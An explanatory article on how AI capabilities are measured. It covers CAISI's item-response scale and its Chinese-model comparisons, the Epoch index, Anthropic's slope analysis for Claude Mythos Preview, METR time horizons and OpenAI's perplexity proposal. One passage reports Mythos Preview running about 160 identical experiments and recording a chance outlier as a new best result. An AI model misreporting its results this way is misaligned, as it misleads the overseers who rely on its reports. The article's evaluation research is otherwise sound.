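The models' benchmark averages look much closer than this. GPT-5.5 solved 79% of the abstract puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark and DeepSeek solved 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only 4.4 times DeepSeek's. Both ratios can be right, because averaging over easy and hard tasks hides part of the difference. Suppose DeepSeek solves a third of a benchmark's tasks 95% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 5% of the time, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve the three groups 99.6%, 93% and 43% of the time, for an average of about 79%. The odds calculated from those averages would differ by a factor of less than 4. The ratio of 14 therefore applies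 to a single task, and a benchmark's overall results shouldn't be expected to match it.

When all models have taken the same tests, the 1PL model ranks them in the same order as their total scores. A textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab calls this the sufficiency of sum scores, meaning that the estimate of a model's ability depends only on its total, not on which tasks it solved. CAISI weights the benchmarks, so the ranking follows the weighted total. Beyond ranking, the method can compare models that took different tests and estimate how far apart their abilities are.

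### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months behind, or two

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers nine benchmarks in five domains.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
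| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Score on the scale | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

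CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find hidden text. In PortBench, the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

For the benchmarks where the model works as an agent, CAISI ran every model in the same simple scaffold, the basic agent built into the testing software Inspect. It gave each model a budget of one million weighted tokens for CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. An output token counts in full, each distinct input token counts 23%, and every input token, including repeats, counts another 2%. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct ones, but rereads them until its total input reaches 10 million, has used 492,000 weighted tokens, nearly the whole budget for SWE-Bench Verified. The same token budget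 can cost different amounts of money for different models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared their costs, so an attacker with a fixed amount of money might get somewhat more out of DeepSeek than the scale suggests.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model performs similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model performs about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

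Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. This stops mathematics from counting three times because it has three benchmarks, but it gives a lot of weight to any benchmark that is the only one in its domain. Applying these weights to the nine benchmarks in the table gives GPT-5.5 an average of 83% and DeepSeek 63%. CTF-Archive-Diamond contributes 7.8 points of this 20-point gap, ARC-AGI-2 contributes 6.6, PortBench contributes 3.4, and the other six benchmarks together contribute 2.2.

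On those six, DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 score about the same, with plain averages of 88% and 87%. Dropping the other three benchmarks from the scale would therefore probably remove most of the 199-point gap between the two models, a gap about seven times the stated margin of error. The margin seems to cover chance variation on the chosen benchmarks, and it does not show how the result would change with different ones.

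Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on openly available models, attribute the large gap to the same three results. They note that CAISI extrapolated one of them, keeps the tasks of another private and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They are right that these results produce the gap, but that is a weak objection by itself. All four models score at least 90% on all three mathematics benchmarks, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher, so any sensible scale would get most of its information from the harder tests.

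CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it picked tests on which the Chinese model does badly. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose which results to report. The tasks in PortBench and in the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are also held out from the public, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them, though a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Committing in advance doesn't make the chosen benchmarks representative of all useful or dangerous abilities.

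DeepSeek scores 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 44% on PortBench, which is held out. GPT-5.4 mini's score falls by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%, so DeepSeek's drop does not prove that it trained on the public tests. Both models may have seen the public tasks in training, or PortBench may be harder in a way that separates the strongest models from the rest.

DeepSeek's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond rests on weaker evidence than the other scores. CAISI ran only a subset of the challenges and used item response theory to estimate the full result. The usual method is to estimate the model's ability θ from the completed tasks, use each remaining task's difficulty δ to calculate the probability of success, σ(θ − δ), and average these probabilities with the real results. This is better than averaging the completed tasks alone because it corrects for a subset that happens to be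 easy. But the difficulties come from other models' results, so the estimate assumes that the same challenges are hard for DeepSeek and can't reveal an unusual strength or weakness on tasks it never attempted.

CAISI doesn't state how many challenges it ran, how it chose them or whether the θ behind the estimate came from cyber tasks alone. If it came from all the benchmarks, DeepSeek's cyber score partly reflects its performance on mathematics. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cyber benchmark in the table, so anyone using the table to judge how dangerous DeepSeek is in this domain would be relying on one partly estimated number.

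Converting points into months adds further uncertainty. DeepSeek's 800 points match the American frontier of about August 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 999 in February 2026. The frontier therefore rose roughly 33 points a month, so a margin of 28 points equals a little less than a month. The estimated lag may also be biased. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 counts a model as part of a country's frontier if it outscores every earlier model from that country. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to reach a given score has often had some luck, which favours the country with more models in the test. If CAISI tests more American models, it will tend to date American progress slightly too early and overstate the lag.

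Other scales produce different results. Brand and Lambert cite the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses item response theory and shows a gap of three to seven months between open and closed models. That comparison differs slightly from one between China and the United States. Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder contrasts the widening gap on CAISI's chart with a roughly constant one on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

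### GLM-5.2: two scales and two answers

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. This time it fitted separate overall and cyber scales. GLM-5.2 matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 on the overall scale and Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on the cyber scale. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

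CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) fitted the overall scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models. Four of the benchmarks cover cyber, three software, five science and knowledge, and three mathematics. Some benchmarks that older models were tested on no longer appear in the main results, but they link those models to the newer ones. The main results leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek's weakest benchmarks, and add ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. So the change from DeepSeek's eight-month lag to GLM-5.2's six-month lag isn't good evidence that China was catching up. On the seven benchmarks that CAISI ran in full for both models, their scores differ by at most 2.1 points.

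Independent testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) partly supports the cyber result. It also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but on a second kind of test, GLM-5.2 matched only the older Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

Neither CAISI report sets a score above which a model counts as dangerous. The scale is more naturally used to estimate how long defenders have before an ability found only in closed models becomes available to anyone. The cyber scale is the better guide for that purpose, because the overall scale is partly based on high-school mathematics problems. CAISI has since assessed the cyber capabilities of two more Chinese models. It published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026) and one of GLM-5.3 in September.

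The July report describes its test conditions in unusual detail, and several of them affect what the scores mean.

CAISI tested the American closed models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) with their system-level safeguards off, meaning the filters that a company runs around a model. It left every model's refusal training in place. This is a reasonable way to compare abilities, but it doesn't compare what an ordinary attacker can get. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 captured 40.7% of the flags and GLM-5.2 captured 21.4%. The public can download GLM-5.2 as CAISI tested it, but can't normally use GPT-5.5 or the other closed models without their filters.

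Refusals probably didn't lower GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, because it never refused in a separate check on ten of the tasks. It did refuse most of a set of openly malicious requests. For the American models, CAISI ran the check on the public versions with their filters on, so it doesn't show how often those models' built-in refusals interfered with the capability tests.

For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5% to 10% lower. The prompt may mainly help the grader find the answer, in which case it prevents correct answers from being marked wrong. But CAISI doesn't state whether every model received it. The mathematics scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek match those published in May, before GLM-5.2 came out, which suggests that CAISI reused the old results and that only GLM-5.2 had the new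 prompt. All the models in the table scored at least 95%, so a drop of 5% to 10% would move GLM-5.2 from the top group to last place in mathematics. The effect on the overall scale would be smaller.

CAISI also warns that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Its scores can therefore be compared with each other but not with a developer's. Even comparing CAISI's own scores is fair only if the simple set-up lowers every model's scores by about the same amount. That assumption failed for DeepSeek-R1 in the EU study.

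Brand and Lambert doubt that CAISI's fixed set-up compares models fairly. They argue that developers train models to work in fuller scaffolds such as Claude Code, and that a fair comparison would give each model the scaffold and prompts that suit it best. They cite the programming tool Bun, which was moved from one language to another with about a million lines of changes, while benchmarks with simple set-ups suggest that such work is still beyond the models. Tailored set-ups would get closer to each model's best performance, but a difference in scores could then come from the scaffold instead of the model. A fixed set-up avoids differences between scaffolds, but it only shows how models compare in that set-up.

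CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026. This is a useful check that CAISI was running the model properly, but both tests consist of questions and answers, so it provides little evidence about whether the agent set-up worked equally well.

### What the one-parameter model assumes

The 1PL model assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's capability. GLM-5.2's two matches suggest that this is only roughly true. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from many agent benchmarks, also used 1PL fits and found that the benchmarks share a common signal but each have substantial variation of their own. A single score is a fair summary for models with similar profiles, but it can mislead for a model that is unusually good at, for example, finding software flaws, which is the kind of model a dangerous-capability test should detect.

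It also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter or 2PL model drops this assumption by giving each task a discrimination aⱼ:

pᵢⱼ = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A task with a high aⱼ has a steep curve, so models just below its difficulty nearly always fail and models just above it nearly always succeed. Success depends much less on capability when aⱼ is low, as on a task where luck or an ambiguous grader plays a large part. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. The data rejected equal discrimination on all eight, and the fitted values of aⱼ varied by about a factor of ten within each benchmark. These benchmarks measure refusals and truthfulness, so the result may not carry over exactly to capability tasks, but it would be surprising if CAISI's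 tasks were all equally informative.

CAISI says it chose the 1PL model for its simplicity and strong predictive performance, but it publishes no figures on predictive performance. A better argument for the choice is that richer statistical models have trouble with small samples. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and checked them in the other. On the benchmark AdvBench, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Statistical assumptions that pull extreme values towards the average raised this to 68%. Each half had up to 96 AI models, while CAISI has 35.

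Adding more dimensions to the statistical model is harder still. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted two- and three-dimensional models to 14 small benchmarks. Repeated fits of the two-dimensional model did not reach the same answer for 13 of them. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* uses a multidimensional model to find out which capabilities individual questions measure, so the approach can be useful for examining benchmarks. But a simple model with known faults is probably safer for a government scale built from a few dozen AI models.

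The simple 1PL model is also easier to explain. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that under item response theory, two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability scores if their mistakes fall on items with different discrimination. This can't happen under 1PL if both AI models have taken the same tasks with the same weights.

Even with the 1PL model, CAISI has to estimate many task difficulties from few test-takers. Six of the nine benchmarks in the May table together contain about 1,100 tasks. If all 35 models attempt a task once, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 1 / √(35 × 0.25), or 0.34 units, which is 59 points. For a task that only three of the 35 solve, the standard error is at least 105 points. These errors partly cancel over hundreds of tasks, so CAISI can report a model's capability to within 28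 points. They matter more when CAISI uses the difficulties of individual tasks to fill in missing results.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues studied this problem in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026). AI benchmarks usually have far more questions than human tests, and far fewer models than human tests have test-takers. The capabilities of AI models may also form clusters instead of a bell curve, for instance when several models come from the same developer. The researchers generated artificial results using realistic task properties and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, then checked how well four estimation methods recovered the true values. They covered 18,000 combinations of conditions and three common versions of item response theory.

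The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but they could produce unreliable rankings and task estimates when the set of models is small or unevenly distributed. CAISI's set is both, with only 35 models, many of them close to the frontier. Its rankings may still be right. The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek is visible in the plain scores, and no choice of estimation method is likely to reverse it. The 51-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini is less certain because it is already within the combined margin of error. CAISI doesn't name its estimation method, so outsiders can't tell which of the study's warnings apply.

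The 1PL model also assumes measurement invariance, which fails if one developer's models have seen a task in training. This matters most for the benchmarks that link old and new models, because an error there shifts the scores of a whole generation of models. Zhu found the problem in most of the linking benchmarks that could be tested. The gaps in CAISI's table also aren't random. Another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook explains that results in AI evaluation are usually missing by design, and that newer models tend to be more capable. Held-out benchmarks reduce the risk that training has made the tasks easier, but a new one can't link old and new models unless CAISI also tests the old models on it.

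Outsiders could check most of these assumptions if they had each model's result on each task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes how to use such data to test whether individual tasks work as intended and whether a benchmark measures a single ability. CAISI's two reports contain only averages for each benchmark. CAISI could publish a table of each model's successes and failures on PortBench without revealing the held-out tasks. Others could then refit the scale with different weights, without the imputed results, or with a second dimension for cyber.

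## General capability measures as a proxy for AI research ability

An AI system that could do the work of AI researchers might help build its own successor, which might build the next one faster. Safeguards and laws could then fall behind. AI companies watch for this ability, but it's harder to test than the ability to break into a computer, because research projects can take months and a lot of computing power, and there is often no right answer to grade against.

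General capability measures are a cheaper substitute for direct tests of AI research ability. People use a model's score to judge whether it could do research, and the trend in scores across models to judge whether AI has begun to speed research up. The second judgment depends on the distances between models' scores as well as their order, so it works only if a ten-point gain represents about as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down.

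### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a public scale run by the research group Epoch AI, which developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It uses only each model's overall score on each benchmark, whereas CAISI fits its scale to each model's success or failure on each task.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)). This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The slope corresponds to a task's discrimination.

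WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model whose index score rises from 140 to 150 should improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its own difficulty, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

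A benchmark's slope also depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose each task has a slope of 0.21. If every task has a difficulty of 145, a model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 improves its score from 26% to 74%. If half the tasks have a difficulty of 130 and half 160, the same rise improves its score only from 45% to 55%, because the model could already do most of the easy half and still fails most of the hard half. A fit to benchmark scores can't distinguish this model from one that solves half of each group. A task-level fit could, but companies rarely publish the results it needs, while benchmark scores are available to anyone.

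Epoch also estimates how far scores deviate from the curve. The standard deviation is 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's own noise level. On a benchmark of n independent questions, chance alone would give a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ) / n). Epoch's starting assumption for a typical benchmark is that s is about 0.1, which is as much noise as chance would produce with 25 questions. Most benchmarks are much longer, so the assumption also allows for models being better or worse at a particular subject than their overall capability suggests.

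As on CAISI's scale, only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to its *FAQ*, when the index was new, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks that a model can complete.

The meaning of "general" depends on which benchmarks are in the pool. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 to build a separate cyber index. It also publishes indices for mathematics and software engineering. Software engineering is probably the closest of these to AI research, but its index can't show whether the field is progressing faster than others in the long run, because Epoch scales all the separate indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

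### Using the trend as an alarm

If AI began to automate AI research, capability scores should start to climb faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes watching for this as an early warning. In simulated data, its method reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. The simulations used a single, sharp change of pace, but a real acceleration might be more gradual.

A faster trend can have other causes. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. So the rate of improvement can apparently almost double when people find a better way to train models.

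### Anthropic's slope for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has a capability threshold for automated AI research, and in April 2026 it used the trend to assess whether AI had doubled the pace of its own progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic introduced an internal version of the ECI called the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks link the two sets of data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

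Anthropic took those of its own models that had raised its best score. It fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with three different breakpoints. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of this part of the card, gives the slopes in points a year:

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
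|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The slope before the breakpoint is nearly the same in all three rows, so the old trend was steady. The new trend is much less certain, because only about two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. A slope of 67.4 points a year amounts to about 11 points over that time. If Anthropic had taken two months longer to produce the same model, the ratio would have been about 2 instead of 4.28.

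The size of the jump is uncertain too. Most benchmarks in the AECI are below Mythos Preview's level, and a benchmark provides little information about a model that gets nearly everything right. On Epoch's curve for ARC-AGI, five extra index points raise the expected score by 24 percentage points for a model at 145, but by only about 3 for a model at 160.

Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two samples share most of their benchmarks, so their results tend to agree. If the score were a plain average, the refits would vary only about half as much as the true standard error. Unless Anthropic corrected for this, even its wide error bars may be too narrow. Anthropic was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the jump look larger or smaller.

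Two of the three ratios are at least 2, so Anthropic's conclusion depended mainly on what had caused the rise. The company gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress.

The most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who had made the advances behind the model. They said the AI models of the time hadn't helped them much. This would settle the question if outsiders could check it. Anthropic kept the details secret to protect its research, though it told external reviewers more.

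Anthropic also pointed out that the slope reflects past progress. If AI helped to build Mythos Preview, that help came from earlier models, and the effect of Mythos Preview on later models was still unknown. I find this reading of the slope hard to dispute, but it weakens the case for using the trend as an alarm.

 An alarm of this kind would go off only after a company had been using the responsible model in its research for months.

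The third reason concerned productivity. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure is rough because it came from an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses. Anthropic argued that research also needs computing power, so faster staff don't speed up progress by the same factor. It estimated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2, and that reaching 2 would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what staff reported.

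If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply a power of about 0.19, because 40^0.19 is about 2. A fourfold productivity gain would then speed up progress by about 1.3 times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the same gain would speed it up by about 1.75 times, which implies a power of about 0.4. On his estimate, progress would double with a productivity gain of less than sixfold, rather than the 40-fold gain in Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's safety margin therefore depends heavily on the size of this power, which nobody has measured well.

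Anthropic followed up on several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias because it had focused on the positive reports, which would have left out any contribution that nobody noticed.

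Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. This is some evidence that the jump was a one-off, but nine days left little time for Mythos Preview to contribute to the newer model.

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The most important factor was its staff's experience of working with the model, which didn't seem close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The index was a reason to look more closely, but Anthropic made the decision by judgement.

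### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A three-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for three hours, or that it can be trusted with every shorter task.

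METR paid programmers at least $50 an hour and timed them on the tasks, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took about eight hours. A model's time horizon depends on both the model and the people METR hires. Someone who already knew the trading program might finish much faster, which would make the same AI performance look less impressive.

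The time horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. In early 2026, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The hardest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of them, so there were too few failures to show the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

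Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's task set can measure. METR estimated its time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This interval lies inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the two estimates alone don't show that Mythos Preview is better.

They don't contradict the jump in Anthropic's index either. If an AECI point is worth about as much as an ECI point, a gain of 11 points corresponds to just over two doublings, which would take the horizon from 12 hours to more than 50. METR's longest tasks are too short to measure a horizon that long.

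Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for weeks to do it. With tasks of up to about 30 hours, METR can set a minimum for a model like Mythos Preview but can't measure how far the model exceeds it.

The time horizon has an advantage over the ECI as a proxy for AI research ability because its tasks involve programming and other technical work. But these tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Lee points out that real work often involves other people and changing goals, and that it may not be clear at the start what needs doing. Choosing a research question is work of this kind.

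### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. The proposal concerns AI capability in general, and its first limit would focus on whether developers can still monitor what their models do. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want to set the limits using perplexity alongside other evaluations. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026).

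Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Testers give the model a text and record the probability that it assigns to each token before seeing it. If the probabilities of the N tokens that actually appear are p₁ to p_N, then:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which would lower the perplexity to about 2.5.

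Perplexity is an attractive measure given the trouble with METR's tasks. No model predicts ordinary text perfectly, so developers don't need to pay anyone to write harder questions.

Companies can't easily compare their models' perplexity figures. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models predicted the word equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. Measuring uncertainty per character would solve this problem, but the companies would also have to use the same texts and make sure no model had seen them in training.

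Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its own figures over time, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

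Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published his own proposals a few hours earlier and welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure. He wants the limits written into law. One of his proposals would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Applying that rule would require a way to decide which models are "much more capable".

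Perplexity alone would be a poor proxy for AI research ability. A company could stop training its model to predict text better and instead train it to reason or complete tasks, which might make the model a much better researcher without changing its perplexity much.

### How well general scores could track research ability

Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their field. If a model performs at an ECI level of 160 on one benchmark and 145 on 19 equally informative others, its overall ECI will be only about 146. A model that was exceptionally good at machine-learning research but ordinary elsewhere could therefore get an unremarkable score. This may not matter much while the strongest research models are also the strongest general ones, but a company could train a specialised model for internal use.

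The distances on such a scale are also less reliable than the order. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu audited a scale separate from the ECI, fitted to scores that Epoch had collected. The two scales agree closely on rankings (rank correlation 0.930 across 504 models), but they link old and new models differently. Zhu fits ten linking benchmarks first and then holds them fixed, so any fault in them affects every other estimate, whereas Epoch fits all its benchmarks together. The audit is therefore a reason for caution about the ECI, but it does not show that the ECI has the same faults.

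The six linking benchmarks that behaved differently for models released in different years were MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC (a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI). All six are question-and-answer tests published between 2018 and 2023, so newer models could easily have been trained on them. But models from different years also differ in other ways, and Zhu doesn't treat the result as proof of contamination.

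Zhu's main test compared models released before and after each benchmark's publication. Zhu could apply it to only three of the ten linking benchmarks, because nearly all the models were newer than the other seven. The appendix shows that it flagged all three: WeirdML, a mathematics test called OTIS Mock AIME, and METR's time horizon. The evidence on the time horizon is fairly weak (p = 0.026), and newer models may have had more training on long tasks. Still, Zhu kept these three when rebuilding the scale without the other six flagged benchmarks. The hardest part of the MATH benchmark was the only one of the ten that neither test flagged.

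Removing the six barely changed the ranking but changed the distances between models, and Anthropic's slope ratio depends on those distances. The ratio would stay the same if every distance on the scale doubled, but not if only the top of the scale were stretched. If the true gain after Opus 4.6 were half the gain measured by the AECI, the ratio would fall from 4.28 to 2.14. Anthropic's heavy use of internal benchmarks should reduce contamination from public test questions, but it also makes the scale harder for outsiders to check, and the company may have tuned its models with those benchmarks in mind.

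Zhu also compared the scale with question-level results on five benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.728, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.098. The chess comparison covered 20 models of fairly similar ability, so it probably exaggerates the mismatch. Even so, a model's place on a general scale can be a poor guide to its performance on a particular kind of task.

### Direct tests of AI research

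Tests of research skills may also be a poor measure of whether a model can do a researcher's job. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another web summary of the system card, reports that the model reached the top of all Anthropic's task-based tests of automated research. It made one piece of low-level code run 399 times faster and sped up the training of a language model 52-fold. Yet only one of 18 people in an internal survey thought it could replace an entry-level researcher.

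The model's mistakes help explain the gap. According to *Section 2* of the same summary, the model ran about 160 experiments with identical code to get a favourable measurement, then recorded a chance outlier as a new best result. A grader that checked only the final number might have counted this as progress.

An external partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a harder test, based on an unpublished machine-learning project. The model rediscovered four of the project's five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. Anthropic reports an estimate that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find, build and test those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it ran out of time, but also because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The task was unusually suitable for AI because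 it had a clear goal and quick feedback. The improvement over Opus 4.6 is in the same direction as the change in Anthropic's index, but one project with five insights is too small a sample to check the size of that change.

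## Indices that combine capability and safeguards in one number

CAISI's scale and the ECI measure only what a model can do. The risk of misuse also depends on the model's safeguards, because a model that could help with an attack but always refuses adds little danger as long as the refusals hold. Some organisations therefore test both and combine the results in one number. They have to choose how far good safeguards can offset high capability, and this choice can change which of two models looks safer.

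### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four areas of risk: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and combines them into a Risk Index that rises with capability and falls with safety.

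Some of Concordia's benchmarks test ability. Others test honesty, refusals or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The first monitoring round, for the third quarter of 2025, included these results:

| Area | Benchmark | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for attacks | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
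| Cyber | CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software flaws | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Cyber | CyBench | Capture-the-flag challenges | Best score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| Biology | BioLP-Bench | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| Biology | SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| Chemistry | WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Slight rise |
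| Chemistry | SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful requests | 30% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| Several | StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| Loss of control | MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 |

The Safety Score depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. On SciKnowEval, another test of refusals in biology, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests, compared with 15% on SOSBench-Bio.

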